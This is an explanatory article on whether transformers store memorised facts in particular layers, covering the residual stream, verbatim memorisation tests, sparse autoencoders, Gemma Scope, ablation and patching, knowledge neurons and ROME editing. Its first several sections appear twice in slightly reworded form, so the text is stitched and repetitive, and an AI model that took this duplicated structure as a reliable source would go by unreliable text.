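# Are memorised facts stored in particular layers of a transformer? Evidence from sparse autoencoder features

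## Memorised facts, transformer layers and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to a hundred or so in large ones. After training on large amounts of text, a model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", and it can sometimes recite a passage of its training text word for word. The model acquires this content as training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so the content is stored somewhere in those weights.

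Correcting one outdated fact in a transformer, or keeping the model from reciting somebody's phone number, is easier if the content is localised (it sits in, or depends on, a small share of the layers) than if it is distributed over the whole stack. Researchers also disagree about which kind of component stores facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI models, describes two rival hypotheses, one that puts knowledge in the MLP layers and one that gives the larger role to attention. Since 2023 researchers have also been able to study where facts are stored with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many simple features.

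### A token's way through the layers

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

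Each layer makes two additions. Its attention layer moves information between positions, through several attention heads that work in parallel: at the word "is" in the Merkel prompt, a head can copy in something from the position of "Merkel". Its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It spreads the vector over a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and maps the result back to the original size. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the update at one position essentially as

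h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ. The attention output a(ℓ) depends on this position and all earlier ones, and the MLP output m(ℓ) depends only on h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) at this position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If one writes the update out for all L layers, the final vector turns out to be a plain sum:

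h(L) = embedding + a(0) + m(0) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so whatever layer 5 contributes is still there at layer 12 unless a layer in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancelling, in neurons and heads that add roughly the negative of what they take in, but contributions persist by default. If layer 5 adds a direction that stands for "plays basketball", a researcher who examines the residual stream at layer 12 will find that direction, even though layer 12 did not add it.

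Some associations may not need a layer. The residual stream carries the token embedding past the layers directly to the unembedding matrix, and Elhage and colleagues note that this direct path helps predict simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Facts and recited passages

"Memorised" covers two kinds of content, one of which is facts. A fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, as in (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). A model recalls a fact when it gives the answer to a prompt that supplies the subject and the relation. The prompt's wording can vary, and the relation may come before or after the subject. The answer is often a single word, so one prediction at one position is enough to show whether the model recalled the fact.

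*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition of verbatim memorisation, which concerns the exact wording of a passage. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k tokens in the training data and the model, given those k tokens, produces it under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable next token. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. In practice, researchers give the model the first k tokens of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the next k, though the two lengths need not match. Most studies use prefixes of 30 to 50 tokens, according to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025). That paper also describes a softer measure, the memorisation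 score, which is the share of tokens in the continuation that match the original. According to *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), earlier work has mostly shown the model the prefix without the text that surrounded it.

An exact match does not prove memorisation, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, using Wikipedia passages from inside and outside that corpus. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced passages from outside the corpus about 24% as often as those from inside it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorisation were therefore false positives. They propose running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data and counting only what exceeds that baseline.

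The difference between facts and passages also affects any search for where they are stored. Recalling a fact takes one correct prediction, but reciting a 50-token passage takes fifty in a row, and greedy decoding fails the test at the first wrong token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a probabilistic version of the test, which multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens. If each token has probability 0.99, the model produces the whole passage about 60% of the time, but at 0.9 per token it does so only about 0.5% of the time. A mild disturbance almost anywhere in the network can therefore prevent an exact recitation, and a researcher who counts only exact matches may wrongly conclude that the passage depended on whichever layer was disturbed.

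### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in an activation (the vector at some point inside the model) are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap somewhat. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once.

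A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers collect a great many activations from a finished model, leave the model itself unchanged, and train the SAE to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

e = h − ĥ

The encoder turns h into a list f of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ. Each column of W_dec is the direction d_i of one feature, and the reconstruction error e is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Put together, the three lines say that

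h = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + e

and this holds exactly, because e is by definition the remainder. The function σ keeps strengths from going negative. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, and JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that the SAE learns for each feature.

Accuracy alone would make a poor training goal. With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector, and most of them use thousands of features at once and mean nothing to a reader. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore minimise the squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

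‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + …)

Every active feature now adds a penalty to the loss, and λ controls its size. Raising λ makes the descriptions shorter but less faithful to the activation, while at low values they are faithful but too long to read. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that belong in the description. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage by using TopK, which fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty.

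SAEs have more features than the activation has dimensions because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If the model represents more than n properties, a dictionary with n entries would have to merge some of them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of 512 neurons. Recovering more feature values than the activation has dimensions is impossible in general, and it is feasible here only because the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Researchers choose the number of features, and a feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so a claim such as "one feature carries this fact" is always relative to the SAE's size.

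The reconstruction error is also large enough to matter. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced h with ĥ at that layer as GPT-4 ran. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Part of what a model uses to recite a passage could easily be in e, which the features don't capture.

### Where SAEs attach, and Gemma Scope

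Researchers can train an SAE on the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. An SAE trained on an attention or MLP output describes what that component adds at that layer, while one trained on the residual stream describes the sum of everything added up to that point. Finding where a fact comes from requires distinguishing between them, because a residual-stream feature at layer 12 can come from layer 5.

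Comparing layers requires SAEs at every layer, but until 2024 most work on larger models had looked at one layer at a time. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides an open set of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. The set covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2B model (26 layers) and the 9B model (42 layers), plus three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Every layer of the 2B model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and selected layers have versions with up to a million. The SAEs use JumpReLU, with a sparsity penalty that counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. Training the set took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why so much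 later work relies on it.

Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much worse the model's predictions get when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The effect was consistently larger for residual-stream SAEs than for the other two kinds. They suspect this is because the residual stream is the only channel between early and late layers, whereas a single layer's output is a small part of the total and the model can tolerate quite large errors in it.

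McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the approach to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained models that span several layers. When they assembled a multi-layer model from single-layer SAEs, they kept selecting features from different layers that represented nearly the same concept, because the residual stream persists across layers, and they had to devise a procedure to remove the duplicates. A single feature may also be spread over several layers, so that each single-layer SAE captures only part of it.

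### Ablation, patching and steering

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activation and observe the output, because the feature being active on a fact does not show that the model uses that feature.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Ablating one SAE feature means subtracting its term, f_i d_i, from h and leaving everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, which reduced the prediction of the letter "s" more than any other, as expected from words like "let's". Ablation can mislead, especially when another part of the network takes over the removed component's function.

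Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, we can run the Merkel prompt, run it again with Bill Gates as the subject, and copy the vector at the name from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "German" to "English", the copied vector contained the information that determined the answer. Cunningham and colleagues patch only chosen features. For each one, they multiply the feature's direction by the difference in its strength between the two runs and add the result to h.

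Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction d to the model's activation h as it generates text, giving h + αd. This shows what adding the direction can cause, but not what the model relies on when it isn't steered.

### Three meanings of "stored in layer n"

Hochman and colleagues remark that even the term "retrieval" is not well defined in this literature, and "stored" is no better off. People who say that a fact is stored in layer n may mean any of three things:

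- **Reading.** Layer n is the earliest point at which an observer can read the answer off the activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that the observer trains for the purpose.
- **Disturbance.** The model loses the answer when someone ablates or patches layer n.
- **Weights.** The numbers that encode the fact are in layer n's own matrices.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced facts such as "Tim Duncan plays basketball" in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. Random guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, and the threshold screens out many of these lucky guesses. The results are averages over athletes, but Duncan can serve as a typical example.

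The sport can be read from the vector at the last token of the athlete's name by about layer 6, where a probe picks the right sport for roughly 90% of athletes. The probe's accuracy levels off around layer 8. The model has to produce the answer at the end of the prompt, though, and the attention heads that carry the sport to that position are in layer 16 and above. The most important is head 20 of layer 16.

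Interventions on the model implicate a more scattered set of layers. Ablating the attention output of layer 0 or layer 1 broke the lookup, but these layers seem only to combine "Tim" and "Duncan" at one position, which the model must do before it can identify anyone. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 also had a large effect on what the layer 16 head passed on, even though the probe could already read the sport before those layers. The team guesses that these MLP layers amplify a signal from earlier layers.

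The team chose MLP layers 2 to 6 as the location of the weights that store these facts. They averaged out all attention from layer 2 onwards, which left little more than a stack of MLP layers, and read the sport with a probe built from the weights of the layer 16 head. This simplified model still got 85% of athletes right by layer 6. However, they say that almost any end point between layers 4 and 15 would have worked, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. They also inferred the location from ablations and probes, and did not read individual facts directly from the weights.

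So for one fact, reading points to layer 6, disturbance points to layers 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 16, and the weights point to layers 2 to 6. These results don't contradict each other.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, examined the weights more directly. They split the matrices of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, into simple pieces and looked for pieces that the model needs for "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" but not for a matching sentence about Tiger Woods and golf. They found two, both in the MLP of layer 0, one active on part of "Kobe" and one on "Bryant". Suppressing them sharply reduced the probability of "basketball" and had little effect on the golf sentence. Christensen and Smith suggest that the network may store the fact there, well before the middle layers that earlier researchers had favoured. I would be more cautious about that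 conclusion, since it rests on only two sentences.

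## Memorised facts, transformer layers and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to about a hundred in large ones. After training on very large amounts of text, a model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", and it can sometimes recite a passage of its training text word for word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and this content is stored somewhere in them.

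Correcting one outdated fact, or keeping a model from reciting somebody's phone number, is easier if the content is localised (it sits in, or depends on, a small share of the layers) than if it is distributed across all of them. Researchers disagree about which kind of component stores facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI models, sets out two rival hypotheses, one that puts knowledge in the MLP layers and one that gives the larger role to attention. Since 2023 researchers have also been able to study where facts are stored using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many simple features.

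### A token's way through the layers

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position carries its vector through the model, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

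Each layer makes two additions. Its attention layer moves information between positions, through several attention heads that work in parallel: at the word "is" in the Merkel prompt, a head can copy in something from the position of "Merkel". Its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It spreads the vector over a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and maps the result back to the original size. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the update at one position essentially as

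h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ. The attention output a(ℓ) depends on this position and all earlier ones, and the MLP output m(ℓ) depends only on h(ℓ) + a(ℓ) at this position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If one writes the update out for all L layers, the final vector turns out to be a plain sum:

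h(L) = embedding + a(0) + m(0) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so by default whatever layer 5 adds is still there at layer 12. A layer in between can cancel it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons and heads that add roughly the negative of what they take in. If layer 5 adds a direction that stands for "plays basketball", a researcher who examines the residual stream at layer 12 will find that direction, even though layer 12 did not add it.

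Some associations may not need any layer, because the embedding can pass directly through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues note that this direct path helps predict simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

### Facts and recited passages

"Memorised" covers two kinds of content, one of which is facts. A fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). Factual recall means giving the answer when a prompt supplies the subject and the relation. The prompt's wording can vary, and the relation may come before or after the subject. The answer is often a single word, so one prediction at one position is enough to show whether the model recalls the fact.

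*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the standard definition of verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a passage's exact wording. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if some k tokens precede it in the training data and the model, when prompted with them, produces the string under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable. In practice, researchers prompt the model with the first k tokens of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the next k, though the two lengths can differ. Most studies use prefixes of 30 to 50 tokens, according to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025). It also describes a less strict measure, the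 memorisation score, which is the share of tokens in the continuation that match the original. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) adds that earlier work mostly prompted the model with the prefix alone, without the text that surrounded it.

An exact match does not prove memorisation, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, using Wikipedia passages from inside and outside that corpus. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced passages from outside the corpus about 24% as often as passages from inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was false positives. They propose running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data and counting only what exceeds that baseline.

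The difference between facts and memorised passages also affects any search for where they are stored. Recalling a fact takes one correct prediction, but reciting a 50-token passage takes fifty in a row, and greedy decoding fails the test at the first wrong token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the probabilistic version of the test, which multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens. If each token has probability 0.99, the model produces the whole passage about 60% of the time, but at 0.9 per token it does so about 0.5% of the time. A mild disturbance almost anywhere in the network can therefore prevent exact recitation, and a researcher who counts only exact matches may conclude that the passage depended on whichever layer they disturbed.

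### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation (the vector at some point inside the model) are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the vector space and tolerating some overlap between directions. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at once.

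A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers collect a great many activations from a finished model, leave the model itself unchanged, and train the SAE to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

e = h − ĥ

The encoder turns h into a list f of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ. Each column of W_dec is the direction d_i of one feature, and the reconstruction error e is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Put together, the three lines give

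h = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + e

and this holds exactly, because e is by definition the remainder. The function σ keeps strengths from going negative. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, and JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that the SAE learns for each feature.

Accuracy alone would make a poor training goal. With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector, and most of them use a great many features at once and mean nothing to a reader. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, therefore minimise the squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

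‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + …)

Every active feature now adds to the loss, and λ controls how much. With a low λ, the descriptions are faithful but too long to read. Raising λ shortens them but makes them miss more of the activation. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that do belong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using TopK, which fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty.

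SAEs have more features than the activation has dimensions so that they can represent separately the properties the model has packed together. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model has packed in more than n properties, a dictionary with n entries would have to merge some of them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of 512 neurons. Recovering more features than the vector has dimensions is impossible in general, and is feasible here only because the features are sparse. The researcher chooses the number of features, and a feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so any claim that one feature carries a fact is relative to the SAE's size.

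The reconstruction error is also substantial. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with ĥ in place of h at that layer. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Part of what a model uses to recite a passage could easily be in e, which no feature represents.

### Where SAEs attach, and Gemma Scope

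Researchers can train an SAE on the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. An SAE on an attention or MLP output describes what that component adds at one layer, while an SAE on the residual stream describes the sum of everything added up to that point. Researchers who want to know where a fact comes from have to distinguish between these, because a residual-stream feature at layer 12 may have been added by layer 5.

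Comparing layers requires SAEs at every layer, but until 2024 most work on larger models had studied only one layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap with an open set of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. It covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2B model (26 layers) and the 9B model (42 layers), plus three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Every layer of the 2B model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and selected layers have versions with up to a million. The SAEs use JumpReLU, with a penalty on the number of active features rather than the sum of their strengths. The work used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, which few groups outside industry could have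 managed.

Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much the model's predictions worsen when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Predictions consistently worsened more with residual-stream SAEs than with SAEs on attention or MLP outputs. The researchers suspect this is because the residual stream is the bottleneck between early and late layers, whereas a single layer's output is a small part of that stream and the model can tolerate quite large errors in it.

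In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained SAE variants that span several layers. When they assembled one such variant from single-layer SAEs, they kept selecting features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, and had to devise a way to remove the duplicates. A single feature can also be spread over several layers, so that each single-layer SAE captures only part of it.

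### Ablation, patching and steering

A feature can be active on a fact without the model using that feature, so researchers test whether the model uses it by changing its activation and watching the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Ablating one SAE feature means subtracting its term f_i d_i from h and leaving everything else unchanged, including the error. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as expected from words like "let's". Ablation can mislead, especially when another part of the network compensates for the missing component.

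Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. For example, one can run the Merkel prompt and the same prompt with Bill Gates as its subject, then copy the vector at the name from the Gates run into the Merkel run. If the answer changes from "German" to "English", the copied vector carried the information that determined the answer. Cunningham and colleagues patch only chosen features. For each one, they multiply the feature's direction by the difference in its strength between the two runs and add the result to h.

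Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden state, h + αd, as the model generates text. It shows what effects adding that direction can have, but not what the model relies on without steering.

### Three meanings of "stored in layer n"

Hochman and colleagues remark that even "retrieval" lacks a clear definition in this literature, and so does "stored". Someone who says a fact is "stored in layer n" may mean that layer n is the earliest point at which an observer can read the answer off the activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. They may instead mean that the model loses the answer when someone ablates or patches layer n, or that layer n's own weights encode the fact. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge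 caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced facts such as "Tim Duncan plays basketball" in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. Random guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, and the threshold screens out many of the lucky guesses. The results are averages over athletes, but Duncan can serve as a typical example.

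The reading test places the fact at about layer 6 at the name's position. At that layer, a probe on the vector at the last token of the name picks the right sport for roughly 90% of athletes, and its accuracy levels off around layer 8. However, the model has to produce the answer at the end of the prompt, and the attention heads that carry the sport to that position are in layer 16 and above. The most important of these is head 20 of layer 16.

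Experiments that disturb the model implicate a more scattered set of layers. Ablating the attention output of layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic for the lookup, but these layers seem only to bring "Tim" and "Duncan" together at one position, which has to happen before any later layer can identify the player. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 also had a large effect on what the layer 16 head passed on, even though the probe could already read the sport before those layers. The team guesses that they amplify a signal from earlier layers.

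The team settled on MLP layers 2 to 6 as the location of the weights that store the facts. They gave the model only the athlete's name, averaged out all attention from layer 2 onwards so that little more than the MLP layers remained, and read off the sport with a probe derived from the weights of the layer 16 head. This reduced model still got 85% of athletes right by layer 6. However, they write that almost any end point between layers 4 and 15 would have worked, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. They also inferred the location from ablations and probes, and did not read individual facts directly from the weights. Together, these results point to layers ranging from 0 to 16, but they do not contradict each other.

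Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, examined the weights more directly. They split the matrices of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, into simple pieces and looked for pieces that matter for "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" but not for a matching sentence about Tiger Woods and golf. They found two, both in the MLP of layer 0, one active on part of "Kobe" and the other on "Bryant". Suppressing them sharply reduced the probability of "basketball" and had little effect on the golf sentence. Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores the fact, well before the middle layers suggested by earlier work. However, two sentences are weak evidence, and the result would be the same if the pieces only identified the name and a later layer supplied the sport.

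### A measure of concentration

Phrases like "mostly in a few layers" can hide large differences, so it helps to have a number for the disturbance sense. Ablate the output of each of the L layers in turn, and let s(ℓ) be the number of percentage points by which the probability of the right answer falls (count a rise as zero). Then take the k layers with the largest falls and work out their share of the total:

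C(k) = (sum of the k largest s) / (sum of all s)

If the effect is spread evenly, C(k) equals k/L. The further it lies above k/L, the more localised the content.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. If ablating any one of them lowers the score by 2 points, the drops total 52 points. The top three layers account for 6 of those points, so C(3) is 3/26, or 11.5%. If three layers instead produce drops of 30, 25 and 15 points, and the other 23 produce drops totalling 30 points, about 1.3 each, then C(3) is 70%, about six times the even share.

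| k | Even spread (k/26) | Concentrated case, C(k) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 30% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 70% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 72.6% | 3.8 |
| 13 | 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

The ratio depends heavily on k, so a researcher should fix k before looking at the results. Noise is a worse problem because the top layers are chosen for having the largest measured effects, so C(k) exceeds k/L even when nothing is localised. If the 26 effects were random draws from an exponential distribution, the top three would hold 35% of the total on average, three times the even share. Picking the layers using half of the prompts and computing their share on the other half removes most of this bias.

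The measure suits the outputs of single layers but not the residual stream, because ablating the residual stream at layer 20 also removes what layers 0 to 19 have added. It also fails when layers are redundant. If two layers can each supply the answer, ablating either one alone has no effect, so neither contributes to the sum.

Averaging effects across facts before computing C(k) can also mislead. If 26 facts each depend entirely on a different layer of a 26-layer model, C(1) is 100% for every fact. Averaging the effects first gives a flat profile, with C(1) at 3.8%. Researchers who report one curve for hundreds of facts need to compute C(k) for each fact and then average the results.

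## The claim that facts sit in middle MLP layers, and the editing test

The idea that transformers store facts in their MLP layers, mainly the middle ones, developed between 2020 and 2022. It began with a new interpretation of the two weight matrices in each MLP layer.

### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's output for an input x as a sum over its neurons, where f is the non-linear function:

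MLP(x) = f(x · k_1) v_1 + f(x · k_2) v_2 + …

Neuron i has a key k_i in the first matrix and a value v_i in the second. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream. A neuron whose key matched "Angela Merkel" and whose value raised the logit of "German" would in effect store the fact that Merkel is German. The MLP layers have plenty of room for such pairs, since they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

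To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students read the 25 training texts that activated each neuron most and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, these were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

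The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the next word of the neuron's top example at most 3.5% of the time, which is rare but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so the layer's output was usually a blend. The patterns the students found were also not facts about the world. Researchers still use the key-value interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these pairs with SAE features.

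Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to facts. They worked with BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), each in several wordings. For each neuron they took its actual activation w, scaled it up from zero in 20 steps, and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

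score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

The score equals the right-hand side, which is the probability the model would lose if that one neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most wordings of the fact. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in BERT's topmost layers. Setting them to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers rewrote the neurons' values to favour a different answer, the model gave that answer in 34% of cases, compared with none when they did the same to random neurons.

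The researchers adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so the method would have returned only a few neurons however widely BERT spread the fact. The figure of four neurons per fact therefore does not show that facts are highly localised. A 29% fall also leaves most of the probability in place, so other parts of the network still support the answer.

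### Causal tracing and ROME

The claim about the middle layers comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, with a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. It requires three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
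2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its saved clean version. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position shows where a clean activation can recover the answer.

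Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. Strong effects also appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. Restoring only MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

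The peak at layer 15 could come entirely from what earlier layers had added. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now did little, while restoring a later layer worked almost as well as before. The answer must therefore depend on what the MLP layers in between compute.

They inferred from this that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the properties the model has memorised about it. Attention in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

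To test the idea on the weights, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by altering the second matrix W of a single MLP layer. The key k\* is the average activation of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, over a set of short texts that end with the subject. An optimiser then searches for a value v\*, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer without much changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

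W_new = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

where C records how the neurons' activations vary together on ordinary text. If one multiplies W_new by k\*, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v\*. For a key k that has little to do with k\*, the product (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k is close to zero, so the layer's output hardly changes.

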